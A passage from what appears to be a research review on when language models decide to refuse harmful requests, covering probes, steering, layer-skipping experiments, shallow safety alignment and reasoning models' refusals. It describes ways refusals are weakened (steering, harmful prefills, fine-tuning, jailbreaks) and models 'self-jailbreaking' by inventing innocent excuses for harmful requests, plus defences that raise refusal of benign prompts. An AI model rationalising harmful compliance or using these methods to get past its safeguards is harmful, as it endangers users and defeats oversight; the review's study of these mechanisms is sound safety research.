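There is causal evidence that this draft affects whether a model complies. Zhou, Yu and colleagues replaced the middle-layer state of a malicious prompt with corresponding states from normal prompts. All seven chat models they tested then complied more often, by less than two percentage points in the two Llama-2 models and by 23 to 68 points in the other five. Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals, seem to act at the same stage. The classifiers could still distinguish them from normal questions in the early layers, but the lens showed mixed or positive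 words in the middle layers. None of this tests whether the early distinction has any effect, because the intervention did not change the early layers.

### A later start

Three newer studies find that the signal begins higher in the network. Zhang and colleagues compared the activations of paired prompts in three chat models, using 500 pairs of normal prompts and 500 pairs that mixed a normal prompt with a malicious one. In the earliest layers, the mixed pairs were as similar as the normal pairs. A gap opened in the middle layers, widened steeply and then levelled off. They infer that the lower layers cannot identify malicious content at all.

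In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at single neurons, the individual numbers that a layer computes on the way to its update. They kept the 2,500 neurons that best separated harmful from harmless prompts and were not active on ordinary exam questions. Almost none were in the early layers. In two Llama models their count rose sharply between layers 8 and 14, while in Qwen2.5-7B most were in layers 15 to 21.

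In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) found a more gradual rise. They fitted a separate harm direction at each layer and measured how closely the last token's activations aligned with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the alignment for harmful prompts stayed near zero up to about layer 8, then climbed steadily to 0.4 or more at the top of the model, while the alignment for harmless prompts stayed flat.

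Part of the conflict with the 2024 account comes from the instruments. Activations share a large common component, and a difference can be small beside it and still be perfectly consistent. Suppose that at some layer the vectors are

$$h = c \pm u$$

where $c$ is common to all prompts and has length 100, $u$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $c$, and the sign is plus for harmful prompts and minus for harmless ones. The angle between a harmful and a harmless vector is then about 1.1 degrees, so a comparison of similarities would show almost no gap. The alignment with $u$ would be +0.01 for one group and −0.01 for the other, and both would look like zero on a chart. Yet a linear probe that reads along $u$ would never make a mistake. A list of the best single neurons can likewise miss a signal that is spread thinly over thousands of them.

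The layer at which a model appears to recognise harm also depends partly on the choice of classifier. When Zhou, Yu and colleagues added jailbreaks as a third class, the linear classifier scored 39% after the first layer of one Mistral model, barely above the 33% expected by chance. The small neural network scored 98% on the same activations, a level the linear classifier reached only three layers later.

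### Vocabulary or intent

The early layers evidently contain something that separates the two groups, but it could be information about which words appear in the prompt rather than a judgement about harm. In the first layer, attention gives the last token a weighted mix of the vectors of all the words in the prompt, so a classifier applied to this mix has roughly the information it would get by counting words. For the tutorial requests, "attackers" and "exploit" would be enough to get the right answer, even though the network has not yet computed who wants to do what to whom. The same classifier would probably also flag a harmless request to explain to bank staff how attackers exploit weak passwords.

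Zhou, Yu and colleagues took their malicious questions from three safety benchmarks and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write the normal ones. The researchers do not describe any attempt to match the vocabulary of the two sets. They cite the chance-level accuracy at the embedding layer as a sign that their classifiers were not overfitting. But in a chat format every prompt ends with the same marker, so the last token's vector at that layer is identical for all prompts, and no classifier could have beaten chance there even if the two sets used very different words.

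A better text baseline appears among the comparisons that Mohammad and Bayazıt ran. One of their rivals was a linear classifier on the embedding layer alone, before any attention. They scored every method by F1, which balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms and has a maximum of 100. These are results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test set | Embedding layer only | Harm direction across all layers |
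|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (direct harmful requests) | 93.1 | 97.6 |
| WildJailbreak (disguised requests) | 79.4 | 95.8 |
| XSTest (includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous) | 89.6 | 93.7 |
| Average of eight sets | 79.0 | 86.3 |

Direct requests can mostly be classified from their words alone, and the layers add most when a request is disguised. We would expect this if the early signal reflects vocabulary and the later one is closer to intent. The XSTest row fits this explanation less well, since the words there should mislead a classifier and it still scored almost 90. The advantage on disguised requests was also much smaller with another model, OLMo2-7B (94.2 against 98.4). When Mohammad and Bayazıt replaced their harm directions with random ones, the method still scored 77.2 on Llama, so a good deal of what it detects has little to do with harm specifically.

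They also found that the signal starts at different depths for different kinds of harm, near layer 7 for jailbreaks and near layer 19 for social stereotypes. They say jailbreaks show this pattern because the prompts reveal their intent gradually. That confuses position in the text with depth in the network, because the last token can draw on the whole prompt at every layer. A simpler explanation is that jailbreaks have a conspicuous form that early layers can detect, whereas a stereotype can consist of ordinary words that are offensive only in combination.

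Zhang and colleagues trained probes on malicious and benign prompts, then applied them to harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused. The probes classified these prompts as malicious. Alarming vocabulary would explain this, but the probes may instead have learned to detect an upcoming refusal rather than harm, because the models had refused every malicious prompt in the probes' training data and answered every benign one. Following harmful and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary from layer to layer would separate these explanations, but none of these studies did this.

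### Recognising harm and refusing

According to *HARC* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in the activations at the end of the prompt controls refusal. Adding it makes models refuse harmless requests, and removing it stops them from refusing harmful ones. Many researchers used to treat this direction as also measuring how harmful the model judges a request to be.

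*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* challenged this by reading the activations at two places. One is the last token of the user's instruction. The other comes a few tokens later, at the very end of the prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. The model has seen the whole instruction at both. The researchers first located two clusters of activations, for harmful instructions that the model refused and for harmless ones that it accepted. They then checked where the mistakes fell:

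| Instruction | Closest cluster at the end of the instruction | Closest cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | Harmful | Accepted |
| Harmless, but refused | Harmless | Refused |

At the end of the instruction, the activations mostly group by harm, and by the end of the prompt they group by what the model is about to do. Models tend to refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words, yet at the end of the instruction the activations for these requests look like those for other harmless requests. Vocabulary alone does not easily explain this. The shift between the two positions also suggests why Zhang and colleagues' probes grouped such requests with malicious ones, since the probes read the last token of the input.

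In their steering experiment, the researchers followed harmless instructions with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". A judgement of harm, which usually leads to a refusal, now called for an affirmative word. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", so that direction does more than promote refusal words. Steering along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". The researchers interpret this as an unchanged judgement, but this evidence is weaker. "No" is also a refusal word, and they accept in an online discussion of the work that the refusal direction may simply elicit such words, so steering along it could have produced "No" whatever the model's judgement was.

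*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by giving reasoning models a classification task. Steering against compliance made the model say it could not assist, while steering against perceived harmfulness changed its verdict on the content to safe.

The separation between harmfulness and refusal also helps to explain jailbreaks. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Similarly, malicious retraining taught models to accept harmful instructions but left their harmfulness signal largely unchanged. The harmfulness direction also varies more across categories of risk than the refusal direction does.

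This casts doubt on what the layer-by-layer studies measured. Nearly all of them read the last token of the input, where refusal dominates if the prompt includes the closing markers. The steep rise in the middle layers may therefore reflect the model forming a refusal rather than recognising harm. The neurons in *Tripwire* fit this reading. When the researchers held them at the values they usually take on harmful prompts, Llama-3.1-8B refused 31% of ordinary requests, although its answers also got worse. These neurons can evidently cause refusals, whether or not they also detect harm.

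### What the later layers can still change

If recognition and refusal are separate steps, a model should be able to recognise a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it. Li and Harris tested this with FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B that saves computation by skipping some of layers 17 to 32. It gave harmful responses to 42% of the harmful requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 8% for the ordinary model. Running the skipped layers while the model read the prompt lowered the rate to 10%, while running them only as it wrote the answer lowered it to 36%. Most of the increase in harmful responses therefore came from skipping layers during reading. Restoring those layers during reading also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 12% to 28%, which suggests that part of the improvement came from refusing more often in general, not from better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless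 ones.

The amount of computation mattered less than where it happened. Restoring one layer just above the middle while the model was reading cut harmful responses from 50% to 22% in one comparison, and restoring the last layer had no effect.

A linear probe at layer 16 could already separate harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUROC of 0.946. Yet of 200 harmful prompts, the model gave harmful answers to 62 that a probe at layer 20 had flagged as dangerous. Li and Harris then changed whether a single later layer ran while the model read the prompt. Skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, and restoring a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one case. The lower layers computed exactly the same thing in both versions, so the reading at layer 16 cannot explain the difference.

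Only six of the 176 refusals tested, about 3%, reversed when the model lost a layer, however. The experiments also seem to use a model that already skips layers and refuses less reliably than the original, so an ordinary Llama's refusals may be harder to reverse. The results show that a refusal can be reversed even when the framing is readable, but not that refusals usually depend on a single layer.

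The two tutorial requests come from the last of these experiments. Li and Harris replaced only the layer-16 vector at the final token of the developers' request, using the corresponding vector from the attackers' request. The model first said it was not capable of providing tutorials, then outlined how developers can find and repair the weaknesses, without discussing how to attack anyone. A random vector of the same length did not produce the refusal. This is a single pair of prompts, but the transplanted vector seems to have pushed the model towards refusing while conveying very little of what the attackers had asked for. The model could still get the topic from the unchanged earlier tokens of the developers' request.

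## Refuse or comply: what is settled before the reasoning starts

Unlike ordinary chat models, reasoning models can write hundreds of words before they refuse or comply. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) argue in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that the models mostly don't use this space to think over doubtful requests, although developers have hoped they would. Their paper makes the strongest case for early commitment in refusals, and it extends an older finding about chat models.

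### Refusals a few words deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of cases. The base version of the model gave harmful answers 69% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Text that opens with a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely.

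Safety training seems to work mainly by changing how a reply begins. On harmful answers, the chat models' next-token probabilities differed from those of the base models mainly over the first few tokens. As the researchers started the reply with more tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%. They call this *shallow safety alignment* and trace it to the training data. People rarely write example answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and a model that always opens with a refusal is hardly ever penalised for what it would write after a different opening. Adding such examples to the training data made the models harder to attack.

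When a model commits to refusing depends partly on what it was trained to write first. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to write an assessment and an explicit decision before its response. The training's effect was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and faded afterwards. A reasoning model writes something like an assessment first, so it could also commit to refusing at that stage.

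### The first token of the reasoning

Ri and colleagues tested four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and 2,885 benign prompts, many of which superficially resemble harmful ones. They left out several standard sets of harmful requests because the safer models refused most of them. Four guardrail classifiers (models that judge whether content is safe) labelled each final response without seeing the reasoning. A response counted as a refusal if at least three of the four labelled it as one.

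The researchers trained a linear probe to predict that label from the final layer's activations at the first token of the reasoning. For this experiment they ran each model once per prompt and enlarged the benign set to 6,750. As a control, they trained a second classifier on the first word of the reasoning. These are the AUROCs for harmful and benign prompts pooled together:

| Model | Activations at the first token | First word only |
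|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.499 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.949 | 0.500 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.939 | 0.601 |

The abstract gives a lower range, 0.84 to 0.95. That range evidently comes from scoring harmful and benign prompts separately, because two of the pooled results are slightly above its exact upper end, 0.948.

High scores are easier to get on pooled prompts because a probe can reach them by detecting the framing alone. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful prompts and 20% of benign ones, at random within each set, and the sets are the same size. A probe that detects only whether a prompt is harmful would score 0.80 on the pooled prompts and 0.5 on either set by itself.

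Separate scoring removes only part of this advantage, because refusal rates also vary between benchmarks within each set. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of the prompts in one benign benchmark and 3% in another. Given the refusal rates Ri and colleagues report for their five main benchmarks, a score based only on a prompt's benchmark would reach an AUROC of about 0.71 for this model on pooled prompts, and 0.67 on the benign ones alone. The probe does far better, so it detects something more specific than the source of the prompt. But an AUROC of 0.90 can still leave about 40% of the variance in the outcome undecided, as the worked example for the read-time share showed.

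To find where the signal comes from, the researchers trained more probes at 20 evenly spaced points in the prompt. In all four models, the signal was weak through most of the prompt and jumped near the end. Some of this jump is unavoidable, since a model halfway through a prompt has seen only half of the request, and a jailbreak may put the harmful part last. The jump also fits *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, which found that chat models' activations group by whether the instruction is harmful at the end of the instruction and, a few tokens later, by whether the model will refuse or comply.

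During the reasoning, the signal dips. The researchers measured this with a Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between the average refusal and the average compliance with the spread inside each group:

$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t) \rVert^2}{\text{spread within the groups at } t}$$

$J$ was high at the first token, fell as the reasoning continued, and rose again at the end. Five more models, including Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern.

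The valley may have more to do with the denominator of $J$ than with indecision. The first words of different chains are nearly identical, and so are the markers that end them. In between, one chain may be about chemistry and another about copyright, and the final layer's activations mostly reflect whichever word comes next. If the spread grows tenfold and the distance between the groups stays the same, $J$ falls to a tenth with no change in how firmly the outcome is settled. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers some support for this. It found that the last token of a partly written response gives a poor reading of whether the content is harmful, but that inserting the markers that normally open the model's turn makes the reading clear again, so the information was still available but hard to read at ordinary words.

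### After a fifth of the reasoning

A probe can't show whether later reasoning would have changed the outcome, so Ri and colleagues also cut chains of thought short. They generated eight chains for each prompt, kept the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of each one, and sampled eight final responses from each of these prefixes. If $q$ is the share of refusals among the eight responses, the *continuation variance* is

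$$\text{average over prefixes of } 4q(1-q)$$

If all eight responses agree, $q$ is 0 or 1 and the prefix contributes 0. An even split contributes 1, and a split of six to two contributes $4 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. A prompt with seven unanimous prefixes and one that splits six to two has a continuation variance of $0.75/8$, or about 0.09. In all four models, the average continuation variance was already below 0.2 when the prefix contained only the first fifth of the reasoning, and it fell further as the prefix grew.

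The researchers compare this with 0.875, the value expected if every response were a coin toss. That comparison is generous, because few prompts are so evenly balanced before the reasoning begins. Qwen3-8B refused only 13% of the harmful prompts and 6% of the benign ones. Even if it refused every prompt within each set at the same rate, and the reasoning so far had settled nothing, the expected value would be only about 0.29. For this model, a figure somewhat below 0.2 is therefore weaker evidence of early commitment than it seems. Comparing it with the variance when none of the reasoning is fixed would better show how much the first fifth had settled.

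Low continuation variance may also fail to show that the outcome stays the same as reasoning continues. As the researchers describe it, the model wrote its final response directly from the shortened reasoning, which would make this a form of forced answering. In that case, eight responses could all comply after 20% of the reasoning and all refuse after 100%, and the variance would be zero both times. Overall compliance rates at each length provide a partial check. In most of the models, compliance with both harmful and benign prompts tended to rise with longer reasoning, so some outcomes did change. Making the models reason beyond their natural stopping point changed little.

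A fifth of the reasoning can hold several sentences, which may be enough for a decision to form. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in some models the first sentence alone can determine a refusal. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* reports that a brief safety reminder, inserted when the reasoning turns harmful, is needed only in the first few steps. Both findings are compatible with a decision that forms early in the reasoning and with one made before it starts.

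### Changes of stance in the text

Chains of thought about doubtful requests sometimes alternate between possible harm and legitimate uses. To test whether these shifts affect the final response, Ri and colleagues sampled four chains for each of 500 prompts and had three frontier models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the chains, depending on the model, changed stance at least once. For each change, the researchers cut the reasoning just before and just after it and generated 100 final responses from each point.

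Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. About three quarters occurred when at least 95% of the responses already had the same outcome. Significant effects nearly always moved the outcome in the direction of the text.

These percentages count changes, and a few chains account for most of them. Qwen3-8B averaged 1.2 changes per chain although at most a third of its chains had any, so the chains with changes had three or four each on average. A single chain with repeated changes can thus add several ineffective ones to the total. Counted per chain, the models averaged between 0.09 and 0.19 changes with a significant effect, or roughly one for every five to eleven chains. Such changes are uncommon, but a monitor that watches thousands of chains would still encounter hundreds of them. The test would also miss moderate effects. With 100 responses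 on each side, a rise in the refusal rate from 50% to 60% would usually not count as significant.

### Switching the reasoning off

The most direct test of whether reasoning matters is to remove it. Ri and colleagues generated 32 responses to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without. Across models and prompt sets, the majority outcome was the same in both conditions for 70% to 97% of prompts.

The changes among the rest did not make any model better on both sets of prompts. With reasoning, the Qwen, Olmo and Phi models tended to comply more often, including with harmful requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more requests, including benign ones. The researchers conclude that thinking does not improve safety decisions, which seems right for these models. But thinking did affect decisions. In the extreme case, it reversed the usual outcome for 30% of the prompts, which could not happen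 if the reasoning only justified what the model was going to do anyway.

All four models are of moderate size, and larger ones might make better use of their reasoning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, provide a rough check on this. They gave 200 harmful prompts to four models with and without reasoning:

| Model | Did not comply, without reasoning | Did not comply, with reasoning |
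|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.3 | 87.5% | 88.5% |

The totals barely change, even in the two frontier models, but changes in opposite directions could be canceling out. In Qwen3-8B, reasoning coincided with a fall from 70% to 38% for requests about weapons of mass harm and a rise from 80% to 100% for requests that invade someone's privacy. Each category has only about ten prompts, so these swings may be chance, and only a prompt-by-prompt comparison would settle the question.

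Prompting a model to reason doesn't seem to help much either. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) put "Let's think step by step." before each prompt and found only small and inconsistent changes in how often models refused harmless requests. The content of the training responses had a larger effect.

### Defences that aim at the reasoning

Ri and colleagues tested nine defences meant to make models reason more carefully about safety. Three intervene as the model writes, for example by opening its reasoning with "Let's think about safety first." The other six retrain the model. No combination of model and defence lowered both compliance with harmful prompts and refusal of benign ones.

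| Model and defence | Complied with harmful prompts | Refused benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, no defence | 70.6% | 21.2% |
| with the opening sentence | 30.7% | 49.1% |
| retrained with RAPO | 17.7% | 49.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no defence | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| retrained with STAR-1 | 71.7% | 14.8% |

The researchers take this to mean that defences mostly change how willing a model is to refuse in general, without making it better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. That holds for many of the combinations, but in some the model did get better at telling them apart. Without a defence, Olmo refused 29% of harmful prompts and 21% of benign ones, a gap of 8 points. The opening sentence widened the gap to 20 points, and RAPO widened it to 32. An operator might still reject a model that refuses half of all benign requests, though these benign prompts come largely from benchmarks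 built to provoke refusals. With STAR-1, GPT-OSS-20B got worse at telling the two apart, and its gap shrank from 29 points to 14.

The defences that intervene while the model is writing also made its reasoning less varied, with fewer changes of stance in nearly every case, including fewer of the changes that affected the outcome. A safety reminder thus seems to work mainly by setting the direction early, as Qi and colleagues' refusal prefix did in base models.

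Retraining a reasoning model can change how readable the outcome is at the start. Methods that trained a model on reasoning from other sources lowered the first-token AUROC by about 0.11 on average, while those that used the model's own reasoning left it about the same.

### Is the reasoning a rationalisation?

Ri and colleagues conclude that the reasoning "largely serves as post-hoc rationalization". This requires that the decision exist before the reasoning starts and that the reasoning have little influence on it. Switching the reasoning off changed the majority outcome for between 3% and 30% of prompts, so the second condition holds for most prompts but not all. The evidence for the first condition is mainly the probe, which shows that the outcome is readable and predictable. Nobody steered or removed the signal at the first token to test whether the outcome would change.

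The paper and its appendices also lack an important control, a classifier trained on the words of the prompt. Those words might account for much of the probe's success. The paper's comparison rules out only the first word of the reasoning as an explanation, and that word was never likely to predict much. Olmo's score of exactly 0.500 suggests that its chains nearly always began with the same word.

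*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows how much this control can matter in models that sometimes decline questions they can't answer and sometimes make up an answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe at the end of the prompt separated the two outcomes with an AUROC of 0.944, in the same range as Ri and colleagues' results. Yet its accuracy was only 7.4 percentage points higher than the best classifier's built from features of the question. All 147 refusals were for questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all such questions named a year. The probe's margin over the question-based classifier was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, where it could be noise.

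These refusals are about missing knowledge, so the margin may not be the same size for harmful requests. For safety refusals, *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) had already trained classifiers to predict from a prompt's text whether ChatGPT would refuse it. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studied decisions to act or hold back, found that probes had only a modest advantage over the prompt's text before reasoning and a much larger one afterwards.

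Good decisions are also sometimes settled early. Ri and colleagues say that some prompts are clear enough to decide at once, and that their early readings are not a failure in themselves. If a model immediately recognises a request for a nerve agent and then writes three sentences about why it should refuse, those sentences may well give the considerations that its training tied to refusal. Calling them "rationalisation" suggests that the stated reasons differ from the real ones, which none of these experiments tested.

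However, obviousness can't explain all of the early outcomes, because many were wrong. Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of the harmful prompts. Either it did not represent those jailbreaks as harmful, or it did and complied anyway. A probe trained on the final response can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) looked for the framing and the decision separately. They gave Gemma-3-27B unsafe medical requests and used a second model, trained to describe activations in plain language, to describe Gemma's state at each token. A judge that never saw the requests then labelled the descriptions as neutral, concerned about safety or refusing. While Gemma was still reading, concern appeared for 11 of the 14 requests it went on to refuse, but a refusing stance appeared for only 5. The same concern appeared for requests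 it later complied with. In this small sample, the framing was usually present before the answer began and didn't determine what Gemma would do. The descriptions may overstate the framing, though, because the judge may label one as concerned when it only repeats a detail from the request, such as a lethal dose.

### Can a model predict its own refusals?

Asking a model whether it will refuse a request is another way to find out how much is settled in advance. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) described 300 requests, each in about three wordings, to four large models, asked whether they would refuse, and then gave them the same requests in a new conversation. The predictions were right 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B, which predicted far more refusals than it made. Accuracy dropped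 to between 56% and 79% for requests that a model refused in some wordings but not in others.

Much of that drop is built into the test. If a model refuses a request in one wording out of three, a single prediction for all three can be right at most 67% of the time. The design also accounts for what Gondil calls the "sparsity of true ambiguity", his finding that almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. With three answers per request, the rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so that range would be empty almost whatever the models did. The finding therefore gives little support to his inference that models rarely waver.

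The high accuracy on the remaining requests may reflect how obvious they were. Gondil sorted the requests into five levels of harm. Models almost never refused requests at the middle level and refused 57% of those one level up. If they also answered everything below the middle level and refused everything at the top, someone without access to the model could predict whether it would refuse from the harm level alone, and would be right about 93% of the time.

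The test needs a question that is not about the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked one in *Strangers to Themselves*, a study of 12 models and nine kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. They showed each model the exact test items and asked how often it would behave in a given way. Its answers correlated with its measured behaviour at 0.24. The correlation was 0.28 when they asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when they used other models' answers about *themselves*.

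There is some evidence for a narrower kind of self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it, though it adds that this need not involve awareness of their own processing. Blandfort and Pawar found that such training helps only narrowly and changes the behaviour the model is learning to predict. They did not test refusals specifically, but without a similar control, Gondil's results can't show that a model draws on a decision it has already made, because it may only be predicting how an AI model would usually respond to the request.

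## When the reasoning changes a refusal

A model can reach the same outcome on most requests with or without reasoning, while on some requests the reasoning determines the outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for such requests by resampling four open reasoning models.

### Five chains for each prompt

The 1,946 prompts came from five public benchmarks and ranged from clearly harmful to borderline. GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of them that the researchers added 500 more borderline prompts for this test. The grader scored a refusal as 0 and a specific, convincing answer as 1, with partial answers in between.

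For each prompt, they computed the standard deviation of these scores across all 25 responses (five from each of five chains) and across the five responses that shared a chain. If different chains lead to different outcomes, the second standard deviation should be smaller.

| Model | Average score | Average spread for one prompt | Average spread for one prompt and chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
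| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of the fall in spread comes from the smaller samples, because five responses often miss an outcome that 25 would catch. If a model refused a prompt 10% of the time whatever its chain contained, the measured spread would still fall by about a third. That could explain most of the fall in Qwen3-8B, but not the fall in GPT-OSS-20B, whose spread almost disappeared, or the results on the clearest individual prompts. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was asked to teach someone identity theft, two of its five chains led to full compliance in every rerun and the other three always led to refusal.

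We can also use the table to roughly estimate the read-time share, the part of the variance that the prompt alone fixes. If we treat every score as 0 or 1, the share is at least 0.87 for GPT-OSS-20B and between 0.55 and 0.81 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. So the prompt usually determined GPT-OSS-20B's outcome, and where it didn't, the chain of thought determined nearly all of it.

### The first sentence

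To find out where in the chain the outcome settles, Yamaguchi and colleagues picked prompts whose scores varied widely overall but hardly at all once the chain was fixed. If each of a prompt's five chains always led to the same outcome, the prompt qualified only when the chains split three to two. They sampled 32 such prompts for each of two models and restarted the model after every sentence of the chain. This selection ensures that the outcome is open before the chain begins and settled when it ends, so the experiment can show when the outcome settles on these prompts, but not how common such prompts are.

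In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the spread fell sharply near the start, in many cases after a single sentence. The researchers then took opening sentences the model had written and restarted it 15 times from each. For the identity-theft request, one opening described someone asking the model how to commit the crime, and the model refused every time. Another opening had the model itself trying to figure out how someone might commit it, and the average compliance score from that opening was 0.98.

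The same contrast runs through the 28 openings that they list for six harmful prompts. Sorted by how they present the request, the openings give these scores:

| How the opening presents the request | Openings | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else is asking for it | 9 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.07 |
| The model is responding to a query or helping a person | 5 | 0.16 | 0.00–0.39 |
| The model takes up the task as its own | 14 | 0.75 | 0.18–0.99 |

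The openings in the first and last groups differ in whose goal they describe. Nearly all of them name the harmful act, so overlooking it does not explain the difference. The natural next step is to consider whether to give the information when another person wants it, but to solve the problem when the model treats it as its own. This looks like a difference in framing, but it is visible only in the text, because nobody read the activations after these sentences to check whether the model also represented the request as less harmful.

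In ordinary runs, the model draws each token at random from its own probabilities, so its opening varies by chance. A probe at the end of the prompt therefore can't predict which runs will end in refusal.

The openings had broadly similar effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both models are *distilled* from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that their developers trained them to imitate text from that larger model. The researchers suggest that both inherited the association between openings and outcomes from this teacher. They did not try the openings on a model with a different teacher, so the effect could be more general.

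Opening words also have large effects on these models in tasks unrelated to safety. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026), distilled DeepSeek models answered mathematical and factual questions after different first words. "Okay" or "Alright" led to long chains of reasoning in which the model checked and revised its work, while "To" led to short chains that went directly to an answer. On arithmetic in unusual number bases, where checking helps, starting with a word like "Okay" raised accuracy by up to 60%. The short chains did better on questions about capital cities.

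Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues trace this to training data that contains both styles without indicating why each problem called for one or the other. A model trained on such data has to choose early and learns to do so from superficial cues. In a synthetic task with the same structure, small models became highly confident at the point of choice, whether or not they chose correctly.

A similar gap in the training data could explain why a refusal depends on an opening sentence, but the choice between checking and not checking can't. All 28 openings in the refusal experiment begin with "Okay" or "Alright", the words that lead to checking, so the outcomes diverged because of what came after those words.

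### Training a model to reason about rules

GPT-OSS-20B settled more gradually over its chain. OpenAI trained it with *deliberative alignment*, a method for teaching models the text of safety rules and having them reason explicitly about those rules before answering (OpenAI, *Deliberative alignment*, 2024). As Yamaguchi and colleagues describe it, the model first learns from examples to recall the rules and reason from them, and reinforcement learning then rewards it based on a second model's safety judgments. A developer could instead include all the rules in every prompt, but *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) points out that this slows responses and that the model may still miss the rule that applies.

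When GPT-OSS-20B was asked to help with an illegal drug laboratory, its chain of thought cited a policy on illicit behaviour, compared the request with that policy and concluded that the model had to refuse. If the outcome depends on which rule the model recalls and how it applies that rule, we would expect the outcome to settle over several sentences.

The comparison between the two models doesn't isolate the effect of training, however, because GPT-OSS-20B is also larger and has a different architecture. The researchers also had to choose different prompts for each model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wavered over identity theft, while GPT-OSS-20B wavered over a social media post arguing for a ban on surrogacy, which involves many more considerations. Finally, the researchers measured position as a fraction of the chain, so if GPT-OSS-20B wrote shorter chains, it would seem to settle later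 even if it took the same number of sentences.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) avoids some of these problems by applying three training methods to each of three models. In all three models, training on chains of thought that justify a safety decision produced a distinct kind of refusal computation. This supports the view that training changes how a model arrives at a refusal, though it doesn't show that the refusal settles later.

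### When the model talks itself out of the framing

Reasoning can also change the framing after the model has recognised a request as harmful. *Self-Jailbreaking* examines models that developers had trained further in mathematics, science or code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards, they did so for 60% to 95%, yet they still labelled at least 95% of the same requests unsafe when asked to classify them.

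In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, the chain of thought contained an innocent explanation for the request that the user hadn't given. For example, when one model was asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, its chain of thought included the assumption that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences. In more than 85% of the cases with such an explanation, the chain also included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal.

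The researchers measured how these sentences affected the activations of one model, s1.1-7B. Across 102 cases, the signal for perceived harmfulness fell by an average of 2.9 units and the signal for compliance rose by 3.1. They then had the model rewrite each sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. The rewritten sentences left both signals almost unchanged, so the excuse itself caused the shift. Steering the activations back towards perceived harmfulness made the model refuse more often, which shows that the framing can still change the decision at this stage. It doesn't show how much of the original compliance came from the change in framing, because the same training had also made the model more compliant before it began to reason.

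Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data raised s1.1-7B's refusal rate above 95%. About 37% of the reasoning chains that led to safe responses still contained an excuse for complying, so the presence of an excuse does not mean the model will comply.

### The refusal cliff

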